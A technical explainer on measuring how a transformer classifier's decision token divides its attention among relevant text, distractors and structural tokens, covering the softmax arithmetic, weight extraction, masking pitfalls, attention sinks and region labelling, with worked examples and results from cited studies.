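# Measuring where a transformer classifier's decision token attends: relevant text, distractors and structural tokens

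## What a decision token is and what its attention weights measure

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes a text and returns one answer from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or the options in a multiple-choice question. An output layer computes a score for each possible answer from the network's state at a single position in the input, called the decision token. Attention carries information between positions, so the rest of the text can affect the answer only through attention. Attention uses numerical weights, which a program can read and sum over any stretch of the input, such as the text that determines the correct answer, irrelevant text, or the delimiters and templates around both.

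Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They remarked in passing that attention might make models easier to interpret, because many of the patterns they inspected seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. For classifiers, the interest in attention is practical. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), Khan and T placed short messages inside longer documents of office boilerplate and asked Laya, a public classifier, questions about the messages. Laya answered 60.5% of the questions correctly when the message was at the start and 38.4% when 100 tokens of boilerplate came before it, although the message was inside the input window both times. An engineer who sees such a drop will want to know whether the decision token's attention moved from the message to the boilerplate, and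 whether that would explain the errors.

### From text to a row of weights

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and the software adds special tokens, such as separators. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In the original design by Vaswani and colleagues, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

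Both parts add their result to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any point, it is the original token vector plus the output of all the layers so far. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add to the stream.

One head does the following at the decision token. It multiplies the decision token's current state by a learned matrix to get a query vector q. With two further learned matrices it computes a key vector k(j) and a value vector v(j) from the state of every position j. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key length d_k, gives a score:

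s(j) = q · k(j) / √d_k

The softmax function turns the scores into weights, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σᵢ exp(s(i))

Finally the head forms the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ a(j) v(j), multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the product to the decision token's residual stream. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation up to that output matrix is

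Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

Write a(l,h,j) for the weight from the decision token to position j in head h of layer l. The weights of one head in one layer form the decision row. They are never negative and they sum to one. A region R is any set of positions treated as a unit, and its region share is

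share(l,h,R) = Σ a(l,h,j), summed over all j in R

If the regions do not overlap and together cover the input, their shares also sum to one. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, use this definition for models that steer vehicles. They split the input into image tokens, prompt tokens and text the model generated, add up the weights in each group, and average over all heads and layers.

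Some attention weights are zero for every input because the architecture forbids the connection. An analyst can easily mistake these zeros for evidence that the model ignored a token. In 18 of Laya's 28 layers, a position can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side of it. *Verdict* (2026) describes a classifier of the same name that blocks all attention from the tokens of one answer option to those of another.

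### Where the answer leaves the network

Three kinds of decision token are in common use. In encoders of the BERT family, the tokenizer puts a special classification token, [CLS], in front of the text, and the classifier computes its answer from that token's final state. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) says this token must carry all the necessary information from the whole input. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each input produces 144 decision rows, one per head. The information in [CLS] depends on the training task. BERT's pre-training includes judging whether one sentence follows another, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traced most of the context in [CLS] to the tokens around the separator between the two sentences, where one would expect the evidence for that task to be.

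Decoders, the type of transformer behind chatbots, usually give their answer at the last position of the prompt. A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can attend to the whole prompt. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a classifier built from a language model. The state at the last token is a vector h of 5,120 numbers. A matrix W, with one row for each of 255 possible option codes, gives the scores z = Wh, and a softmax over the available options turns these into probabilities. Each row of W starts as a copy of the language model's output row for that code, so before further training the classifier gives option A the same score the language model gave the letter A. *Koa-decision* (2026) keeps the language model's output layer and restricts the choice to one special token per label.

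The mask also affects what information is available to the decision token at other positions. If the context comes before the question, the mask prevents the context tokens' states from depending on the question. *GLiDE* removes the mask in its 16 self-attention layers for this reason. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) does the same in 8 of 32 layers for two of its model sizes. The other layers use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and has no softmax step, so only the 8 full-attention layers have a decision row as defined here.

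The third design gives every answer option its own decision token. Laya's input contains the question, then the options, then the text to be judged. Each option has a name and a short description, preceded by a mask token that serves as its marker. The network produces one score at each marker, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An input with three options has three decision rows in every head, or 1,344 across Laya's 28 layers of 16 heads. In some designs, the scores also depend on information that doesn't pass through the option markers, so the markers' rows show only part of what determines the answer. In the reference formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), each option's score comes from multiplying the marker's vector, element by element, with a separate vector that summarises the text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) takes vectors from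 markers for the text, the instruction and the options, and a small extra transformer then compares the options with one another.

### One head by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into "billing" and "technical", and its input has six tokens: [CLS], the words "charged twice hello again", and a closing separator. The words "charged twice" determine the correct class, so they are the relevant region. The greeting "hello again" is the distractor region, and the two special tokens are the structural region. Suppose also that the attention head uses four-dimensional keys, so √d_k = 2, and that the query at [CLS] is (2, 0, 1, 1). These numbers are made up for the example.

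| Token | Region | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | structural | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| charged | relevant | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.223 |
| twice | relevant | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.082 |
| hello | distractor | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| again | distractor | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
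| separator | structural | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.605 |

The exponentials add up to 33.193, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The region shares, which sum to one, are 0.223 + 0.082 = 0.305 for the relevant text, 0.060 for the distractor and 0.635 for the structural tokens.

Because the weights sum to one, each share depends on all the others. If the separator's score were 0 instead of 3, the total would fall to 14.107 and the relevant share would rise from 0.305 to 0.716, even though the query and the keys of "charged" and "twice" stayed the same. Large weights on a separator are common in trained networks, where the separator often acts as an attention sink, a token that draws much attention but adds little to the output.

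The same head shows why an attention weight is a poor measure of how much a token contributes to the head's output. If "charged" has the value vector (3, 0) and the separator has (0.1, 0), the head adds 0.223 × 3 ≈ 0.67 from "charged" and 0.605 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 from the separator. The separator contributes about a tenth as much as "charged" despite having nearly three times the weight.

### Looking, copying and depending

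If 12% of a classifier's decision token's attention falls on the evidence, then the attention weights on the evidence tokens sum to 0.12, either in one head or on average over several heads. This does not show that the head copied the evidence into the decision token, or that the answer depended on the evidence. Those are separate claims, and each needs its own measurement.

What a head copies depends on the value vectors and the output matrix as well as on the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues show that the query and key matrices determine which positions a head moves information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and how it writes the result. Either pair of matrices can change without the other. Above the first layer, the state at a position also contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends to a separator in layer 10 may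 be picking up content that an earlier head moved there from the evidence.

A classifier's answer depends on a piece of evidence if the answer would change when that evidence was different or the decision token had no access to it. To detect changes too small to flip the answer, researchers track a continuous quantity. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a study of medical coding, uses a margin, the score of the chosen token minus a combined score for its competitors. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), which studies financial documents, measures attention and dependence separately. To measure attention, it sums the decision position's weights over a disclosure and compares the sum with that for a neutral passage in the same slot. To test dependence, it sets chosen weights to zero and records the effect on the decision.

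A region's share of attention can be a poor guide to how much the decision depends on it. In the driving models of Lin and colleagues, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts gets almost the same share of attention in two tasks, 47.46% when the model chooses a direction and 46.85% when it plots a path. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with padding, the log-probability of the correct decision fell by 1.81 in the direction task and 0.09 in the path task. The tasks require different outputs, so the comparison is loose, but a twentyfold difference at nearly equal attention is strong evidence against inferring a region's contribution from its share.

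Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran a closer test on a version of Laya that they had trained further. They moved the name of each answer option onto another option's description to see whether the model would follow the name or the description. In 66.9% of 320 test items, it chose the option that now had the correct name but the wrong description. On average, the markers give 12.3% of their attention to their own option's name tokens in the six layers where that share is highest, and 3.5% in the other layers. The question gets more, at 27.4% in the middle layers. Khan and colleagues then used attention knockout, which blocks chosen connections and measures the change in the output. When they blocked the connections from markers to names in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the misplaced name in only 16.2% of items. Blocking the connections from markers to the question changed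 the rate by at most 2.8 percentage points in any window of four layers. In this model, the connections to the names therefore affected the choice more than those to the question, even though the names received less attention.

Attention was some guide to the effect of blocking the names when measured over groups of layers. Across thirteen four-layer windows, the share of attention on the names correlated at 0.73 with that effect, though the windows overlap, so there are fewer than thirteen independent points. Across the 448 single heads, a head's share on the names correlated at only 0.01 with the effect of disabling that head. Both results come from synthetic data and one architecture, so neither correlation should be assumed to hold for other classifiers.

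In the last layer, the markers give 32.6% of their attention to the text that the classifier is supposed to judge. Yet when Khan and colleagues blocked every connection from the markers to that text in all 28 layers, accuracy on the items with their original names stayed at 90.3%. The classifier probably still uses the text, because it could hardly sort messages this well without it. Other tokens can attend to the text and pass on its content. Laya also has two more layers after the 28, which were not blocked, and all positions mix again there before the model produces its scores.

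## Reading the decision token's attention and marking the regions

If an analyst reads the wrong row of an attention matrix or mislabels its columns, the region share still falls between zero and one, so the error can't be detected from the value alone. Each step of the measurement therefore needs its own check.

### Finding the decision token

The decision token's index depends on everything the software adds to the text before the model runs. A chat template (the fixed wording and special tokens that wrap each message) usually continues after the user's question, so the last token of the prompt belongs to the template, not the question. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. In its prompts, an instruction about the answer format and the template's opening of the reply come between the question and the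 position that produces the answer.

OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, have a more complicated template, which assigns each message to a channel, such as "analysis" for reasoning and "final" for the answer shown to the user (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). If the prompt ends before the final channel opens, the next token is probably a channel marker or the start of the reasoning. The attention at the last position is then used to predict that token rather than to choose an answer.

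Padding can also move the decision token. Software that batches inputs pads the shorter ones to a common length. If the padding is on the right, the last index of a short input holds a padding token, and the decision token is at the last position marked as real in the padding mask. Left padding keeps the decision token at the last index but shifts the rest of the input to the right by the number of padding tokens.

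In classifiers with one marker per option, a search for the marker's token ID can return too many positions. The main models in *Verdict* use [CLS] as the marker, but their input also begins with a [CLS] that belongs to no option. An input with one question and three options therefore has four [CLS] tokens but only three decision tokens. To confirm that a position holds a decision token, the analyst can apply the output layer to the final state there and compare the scores with those the classifier returns. For Laya, this calculation has to include the two extra layers after the encoder.

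### Obtaining the weights

Most current software computes attention with fused kernels, such as FlashAttention, which process the queries and keys in small blocks and never store the full matrix of attention weights. They return the weighted sum of the value vectors but not the weights. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library also provides a basic implementation called "eager". Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that this implementation builds the whole matrix in memory and that one setting switches a model to it, even after loading. The caller must also request the weights, because the library leaves them out of the output by default. In some versions, the request itself changes the implementation. When Hugging Face added PyTorch's fused attention to its BERT code, a request for weights made the library fall back to the slower eager version with a warning, according to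 Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*.

The full matrix has a row for every position, although the analyst needs only the decision token's. For Laya's 448 heads, with four bytes per weight, the difference is large:

| Input length in tokens | One decision row per head | Full matrix per head |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.18 MB | 18 MB |
| 512 | 0.92 MB | 470 MB |
| 2,048 | 3.7 MB | 7.5 GB |
| 8,192 | 14.7 MB | 120 GB |

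The right-hand column applies to a program that keeps the matrices of all 28 layers until the end. A hook, a small function that runs whenever a layer finishes, can save the decision row and discard the rest. The program then has to hold only one layer's matrices at a time, which take up 4.3 GB at 8,192 tokens.

Recomputing only the decision token's row avoids building the full attention matrix. In each layer, the program takes the decision token's query and the keys of all positions, after the model has applied any position encoding. It then computes each head's weights with the usual attention formula, using the model's own scaling factor and mask. Some models share keys between heads. In gpt-oss, each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 key heads, so each set of keys is used for eight decision rows. Hugging Face lets users register a custom attention function that receives the queries,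 keys, values and mask. The function can call a fused kernel for the layer's output and compute the decision token's row separately.

Some kernels also return the logarithm of the softmax denominator. SemanticDiff's *Fix Flash Attention 3 interface for new FA3 return format*, the record of a code change in an image-generation library, shows that recent versions of FlashAttention-3 return it only when the caller sets the option "return_attn_probs", which does not produce a matrix of probabilities despite its name. Dividing exp(s(j)) by the denominator gives the weight on token j. The sum of these weights can reveal errors in the recomputed scores, because wrong scores will usually give a sum other than one. Applying a softmax to the recomputed scores would not reveal these errors, because its outputs always sum to one.

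### Checking the row

With a standard softmax, each row of attention weights must sum to one, up to rounding. Checking the sum catches a program that saved the scores before the softmax, lost some key positions, or summed over queries instead of keys. It can't catch a missing mask, because the softmax normalises the scores whether or not they were masked.

It is easy to lose the attention mask by mistake. Hugging Face warns that its library skips mask creation if a user registers an attention function without a mask function of the same name. The causal, padding and sliding-window limits can then disappear without an error. Another mistake is to supply a mask of ones and zeros where the code expects zeros and minus infinity. The code adds the mask to the scores, so a one raises a score slightly, a zero leaves it unchanged, and no position is masked out. Attention rows still sum to one in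 both cases, so checking the sums does not reveal either mistake.

Comparing the modified model's outputs with those of the original exposes such errors. Khan and colleagues replaced Laya's attention function with an explicit one in 32-bit arithmetic and ran 48 items through both versions. The scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen option was the same every time. They also copied a layer's own activations back into it, which changed nothing.

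How close the match should be depends on the number format. *Verdict* reports tests that reordered options and added padding, neither of which should affect its model. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities moved by at most 0.00000054 in the model's standard design. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, they moved by up to 0.0039. Switching between the two formats changed 0.3% of a trained model's decisions, so an analyst who measures attention in one format and accuracy in the other is studying two slightly different classifiers.

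Matching outputs show that the model ran correctly, but not that the program saved the right attention row. The analyst can check the row by multiplying it by the value vectors and comparing the product with the head's output at the decision token. The row should also contain exact zeros wherever the architecture blocks a connection.

### Layers with restricted, incomplete or missing rows

A sliding window limits the share of attention that a distant region can receive. If the evidence lies more than 64 tokens from an option marker in Laya, its share must be zero in the 18 local layers. Even if the marker gave the evidence all its attention in each of the 10 global layers, the mean over all layers would be only 10/28, or 36%. The problem hardly arises in the study by Khan and colleagues, whose inputs average 101 tokens, but on long documents local and global layers need separate averages.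 The layers of gpt-oss alternate between full attention and a band of 128 tokens, which at the end of a prompt may contain little besides instructions and template text.

Masks can also rule out whole regions. *Verdict* describes a model that answers several questions about one text in a single pass. The input has the text first and then a block for each question, with the question's wording followed by its options. The mask determines which tokens can attend to which:

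| Attending token | Text to be judged | Wording of the same question | Options of the same question | Other questions and their options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text token | yes | no | no | no |
| Question token | yes | yes | all | no |
| Option token, including the marker | yes | yes | its own only | no |

The options of a question also use the same position numbers, and the sliding window is based on these numbers instead of the order in the sequence. Each question's block starts at the number right after the text's last one. As a result, the order of the options and the presence of other questions don't affect the answer, apart from rounding, as long as the same part of the text fits into the input.

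A marker's attention to the other options is zero for every input, but this doesn't show that the model scores each option in isolation. Question tokens can attend to all the options, so a marker can receive information about the other options through them, and its attention to the question region may partly carry this information. The states of the text tokens can't depend on the question. Region labels have to use each token's place in the sequence rather than its position number, because position numbers repeat from one option to the next.

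The Verdict researchers also found a failure that is visible in the attention rows. If all options can attend to one another, their markers end up with the same state, because they are identical tokens with the same position numbers and the same access to the input. The model then gives every option the same probability. In a model with shared position numbers, identical rows for different markers are a reason to suspect an error in the attention mask.

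Rows in gpt-oss don't sum to one, even when everything works. OpenAI gave each attention head a learned number in the softmax denominator, so that the head can attend to no token at all. If b is that number, the weight on token j is

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(s(i)))

The remaining share, exp(b) divided by the same denominator, belongs to no token. The model discards it without rescaling the other weights, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), the term does not depend on the input. The discarded share still varies with the input because the tokens' scores do.

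In the earlier billing-message example, the exponentials summed to 33.193 and the relevant text had a share of 0.305. Adding a learned sink of b = 3 raises the denominator to 53.279, so the relevant share falls to 0.190 and the whole row sums to 0.623. Dividing by 0.623 restores the relevant share to 0.305. This rescaling makes the row comparable with other models but hides how little the head attended to any token. A report should therefore give both the raw and rescaled shares, and list the discarded share as its own region.

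The learned sink also affects the extraction. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* notes that PyTorch's fused attention does not support these models, because the sink requires access to all the scores before the softmax. A program that recomputes the row has to add the sink term itself, because a plain softmax would give incorrect weights that sum to one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss still has ordinary sinks as well, with heavy attention to the first token, particularly in the middle layers.

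In hybrid models, some layers have no decision row, so an "average over all layers" in the two hybrid StartLux-Decision sizes covers only 8 of 32 layers. An analyst should state that number and not enter zeros for the other layers, because those layers can also carry information from the evidence.

### From characters to tokens

Annotations usually mark the evidence by its first and last character, while attention weights belong to tokens. Many tokenizers can return the range of characters each token covers. The analyst should tokenize the complete input once, with the template in place, and use these ranges to find the tokens in each region. Tokenizing the regions separately and adding their lengths can miscount tokens where two pieces of text meet. Khan and T built documents of 1,800 tokens, but the joined text came to about 1,799 when tokenized, give or take two.

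A token can straddle the boundary between two regions, for instance when it includes the space before a word. The analyst then needs a rule, such as assigning the token to the region that holds most of its characters, and should choose it before looking at any attention weights. Each position should end up with exactly one label. The region shares must add up to the row's total, so a missing label will usually make the sum too low, and a double label will usually make it too high.

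### Deciding which text is relevant

Planting the evidence gives the most reliable labels. Khan and T inserted each message into the filler themselves, so they knew where the decisive text was. A language model supplied the correct answers to their questions, and a second language model agreed with it in 94 to 99% of cases, depending on the test set. The relevant region is still probably too large, because it contains the whole message when a few words may be enough to answer the question.

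In natural documents, human annotators can mark a rationale, the words that justify the label. If an annotator stops at the first sufficient sentence, a later sentence with the same information ends up in the distractor region, and attention to it looks like distraction. Annotators therefore need instructions to mark all the evidence.

Distractors need testing as well. Huynh and colleagues added up to five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. For three of their five datasets, they showed each candidate image on its own to a vision-language model and asked whether it contained any of the objects in the question or could support an answer by itself. If the answer was yes for any image in a set, they discarded the set and drew another, up to 15 times. For a fourth dataset, of computer-rendered scenes, they could check the exact contents of each scene without a model. The fifth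 came with its own distractors, which they used without further checks.

They also removed clues that would have identified the distractors. In one dataset, 1,619 of 2,560 questions refer to an object in a coloured box drawn on the image. A model could find the right image just by looking for the box, so they drew boxes in the same colours on the distractors. Text can have similar clues. If the evidence is an informal complaint and the filler is an office notice, the model may attend less to the filler because of its style, not because it lacks evidence.

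The same check works for text. The analyst gives a person or a strong model the question and the filler, without the evidence, and asks whether the filler supports any of the options. Most of the filler that Khan and T used, such as sentences about room bookings and badge rules, probably supports none of them. For sentiment questions, they also used messages with neutral sentiment. Where "neutral" is one of the options, as in the sentiment task of Khan and colleagues, such a message supports that option. It is still useful for testing how a classifier handles competing evidence, but it needs a different label from the office notices.

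### Keeping the question, the options and the decision token apart

Much of a typical input is neither evidence, distractor nor delimiter, and published studies divide this text in different ways. Huynh and colleagues use six groups in one analysis and three in another, while Khan and colleagues divide Laya's input by the role of each token:

| Part of the input | Huynh and colleagues, six groups | Huynh and colleagues, three groups | Khan and colleagues |
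|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | target image | images | text to be judged |
| Distractors | distractor images | images | none in these inputs |
| Question | question | question | question |
| Answer options | question | question | name, colon and description |
| Answer-format instruction | separator | remaining tokens | none in these inputs |
| Delimiters and reply template | separator | remaining tokens | closing separator |
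| First token and system prompt | system and header | remaining tokens | no group of their own |
| Decision token | readout | remaining tokens | marker |

Group names can be misleading. The "separator" group includes the instruction to answer with a letter, which may well affect the output. The "system and header" group combines the first token, a likely attention sink, with the system prompt, which can contain important instructions.

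The question needs its own region because it often gets more attention than the evidence. In the model that Huynh and colleagues examined, the decision token gives 46% of its attention to the question group in layer 14 and no more than 13% to the images in any layer. The images' share of the attention to content in layer 14 is therefore at most 22% if the question counts as content, but 100% if the question counts as structural, because all the other groups are structural too.

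The wording of answer options often overlaps with the evidence, and an analyst who includes the options in the relevant region can't tell whether the classifier attended to the case or to the list of possible answers. A marker's attention to its own option also means something different from its attention to a competing option. With one marker per option, each option's text should therefore count as "own" in its own marker's row and "other" in the rest.

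The decision token needs a separate label because a head can put much of its weight on the position it is updating. In layer 0 of Laya, the markers give 87.7% of their attention to markers, including themselves. If the analyst counts markers as structural and removes them, the content shares in that layer cover only the remaining 12.3% of the attention.

How far these choices can move a result is easy to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a decision row has 0.06 on the relevant text, 0.04 on distractors, 0.40 on the question, 0.10 on the answer-format instruction, 0.35 on delimiters and template, and 0.05 on the decision token itself. The content share of the relevant text, its share after removing the structural tokens and rescaling the rest, depends on what counts as structural:

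| Structural region | Weight that remains | Content share of the relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and template | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| The same plus the instruction | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| The same plus the question | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| The same plus the decision token | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The attention weights are identical in all four cases, and the ratio of relevant to distractor attention is always 1.5. A difference between a content share of 0.09 in one study and 0.60 in another might therefore come only from labeling. Studies should publish the raw share of every region along with any rescaled figure. It also helps to start with many small regions, since they can be merged later by adding their shares.

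Other studies classify tokens by rules that don't transfer directly. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sorts them by type, such as formatting, closing delimiters and parts of words. This rule would count a line break inside a customer's message as formatting, even if it is part of the evidence. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses classes such as the first token, the previous token and the current token. These classes can overlap, for instance when the previous token is also the first, so their shares may not add up to the row total.

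### Common errors

Off-by-one spans are the easiest error to make. They arise when the analyst counts tokens without the special token at the front, when a template adds a second special token, or when a program includes a span's end position although the tokenizer's range excludes it. In the billing example, moving the distractor region one position to the right changes it from "hello again" to "again" and the separator, which raises its share from 0.060 to 0.635. The same shift lowers the relevant region's share from 0.305 to 0.112. Printing and reading each region's tokens for a few inputs is usually enough to find the mistake.

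Truncation removes evidence without an error message. Laya's released setting allows 512 tokens. The question and options come first, and the software cuts the end of the text to fit. In the tasks Khan and T used, 444 to 485 tokens of text fit, but long option descriptions can reduce this to 319. The software also shortens any option longer than 48 tokens. In *Verdict*, each additional question similarly leaves less room for the text, although none of the evaluated test cases lost any text.

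If truncation removes the evidence, its region is empty and its share of attention is zero. Averaging in these zeros makes a classifier appear to ignore text it never received. Khan and T therefore sorted their inputs by whether the evidence was fully visible, partly visible or cut. Laya's own truncation flag can't replace this step, because it also appears when the software has removed only filler.

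A missing padding mask is harder to notice. Padding tokens should have zero weight, but without the mask they take a share of every attention row. That share depends on the length of the longest input in the batch, so the same message can get different region shares in different batches. To test for this, the analyst can run a few short inputs alone and then in a batch with a long one. The weights on the real tokens should match to within rounding error.

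## Why structural tokens draw so much attention, and how to weight for what they contribute

Structural tokens often receive more than half of the attention in a layer, which is usually normal. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each input had at most 128 tokens, including two [SEP] separators. An even spread would have given the two separators about 1/64 of the attention, but they received over half in layers 6 to 10.

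### Weight with nowhere useful to go

The softmax makes each row of weights sum to one, so a standard head cannot attend to nothing. Many heads respond to one pattern, and most tokens do not fit it. In one head that Clark and colleagues examined, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The researchers suspected that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing.

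To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would affect the output. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how so much attention can have so little effect. Using 992 Wikipedia inputs of the same kind, they measured the length of the vector that each token supplies to a head after the value and output matrices are applied. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. When they multiplied weights by lengths, the contributions of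 special tokens and punctuation were generally small.

Those averages cover all attending positions, and the decision token can differ from the rest. In BERT's last layer, Clark and colleagues found that attention from [CLS] had an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. With that entropy and an input of at most 128 tokens, the two separators can receive at most about 39% of the attention from [CLS]. They measured pre-trained BERT, before any training as a classifier. The structural share also varies with the type of text. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports that BERT pays little attention to [CLS] and [SEP] when the input is source code. The share therefore has to be measured on the classifier's own inputs.

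### Why sinks form, and models that reduce them

In decoders, the strongest attention sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. According to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao and colleagues formally identified these sinks in 2023. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives much the same explanation as for BERT: a head that needs little or no information puts its surplus weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

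That explains why a sink is useful but not how a network produces one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2. The length of that token's hidden-state vector rises sharply at the same layer. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found signs of a coming sink in the geometry of the hidden states two to three layers before it appears. Its researchers could change the sinks in later layers by altering those states, without changing the current layer's attention.

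Probably no single mechanism explains why structural tokens draw so much attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to several components and notes that, for each component, there are other models that have sinks without it. To find the sinks in a given classifier, an analyst should therefore average the attention each position receives, layer by layer, instead of assuming that the first token or the last separator is the only sink.

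Some newer models give heads another way to contribute nothing. In gated attention, which *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* proposed, a head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by a gate g, computed from the attending token's state x:

g = σ(x W_g)

gated output = g ⊙ Σⱼ a(j) v(j)

Here W_g is a learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as an approximate no-op that does not require a sink.

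*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, a separate gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has such gates in its full-attention layers, which are a quarter of its layers. A lower structural share in a gated model than in an ungated one may therefore come from the architecture, so it does not show that the gated model uses the evidence better.

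The learned number in the softmax denominator of gpt-oss also works like a gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a number, b, multiplies every ordinary weight in the row by σ(L − b), where L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. In the billing example with b = 3, this factor is 0.623, which equals the row sum.

### Structural tokens that store information

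The no-op account does not fit every structural token, because a separator or template token can also hold content that heads in earlier layers moved there. In a decoder, the template tokens between the question and the decision token can pass on such content, because they can attend to the question and the decision token can attend to them.

Clark and colleagues doubted this explanation for BERT. If [SEP] summarised a passage, it should attend broadly to that passage, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

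Image generation provides direct evidence that a sink can store content. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen-Image, a transformer that turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise step by step. The prompt ends with five chat-template tokens. On 553 short prompts, 19% of the attention from the image tokens went to those five tokens and 4.6% went to the words of the prompt.

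At the input, the template tokens looked like ordinary empty sinks. When the researchers replaced them with an average taken over 100 other prompts, the picture usually stayed the same, with a median similarity of 0.99. The result was different inside the network, where Li and colleagues blocked the template tokens' attention to the image tokens, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. For the prompt "An apple", the apple disappeared within two layers. The apple survived when they instead blocked the template tokens' attention to the prompt. Apparently the image tokens took the content from the prompt in the first layer, and the template tokens took it from the image tokens in the second.

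The blocking experiment used a single denoising step in an image generator, which differs greatly from a text classifier. It shows that heavy attention to a template token can be attention to stored content, but whether a particular classifier's template tokens store anything would have to be tested separately.

### Telling an empty sink from a store

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* argues that an attention map alone cannot establish a no-op, and adds a condition on value norms and causal tests. Together with the checks that Clark and colleagues and Li and colleagues used, this suggests four things to look at for a structural token with a large share:

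| Check | Empty sink | Store of information |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector it supplies | short | similar to content tokens |
| The same vector on inputs with different content | nearly constant | changes with the content |
| Its own attention in earlier layers | mostly on itself and other structural tokens | partly on content tokens |
| Answer after swapping in its state from an input with a different correct answer | stays the same | moves towards the other input's answer |

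The first three checks need only saved activations, while the fourth, a form of activation patching, gives the strongest evidence. The analyst should run the checks at the layers where the decision token attends heavily to the structural token. In Qwen-Image, checking only at the input would have made the template tokens look empty. The result may also differ between heads, because a token can be a sink for one head and a store for another.

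An empty sink carries no information about the case but can still affect the output. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose steadily as the vectors approached zero.

Cunningham and Cirone attribute this to the direction of the vectors. The first token's vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Small attention weights on many other tokens therefore add up to a drift in a common direction, which the first token partly cancels. This is compatible with the small gradients in BERT, because slightly changing one weight is a much smaller intervention than removing a vector from almost every layer.

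### Structural share, content share and value weighting

The simplest remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and report the structural share beside the others, but the relevant share still depends on the size of the sink, as in the billing example.

The content share removes that dependence. If C is the set of all positions outside the structural region, the content share of a region R within C is

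content(l,h,R) = Σ a(l,h,j) over j in R / Σ a(l,h,j) over j in C

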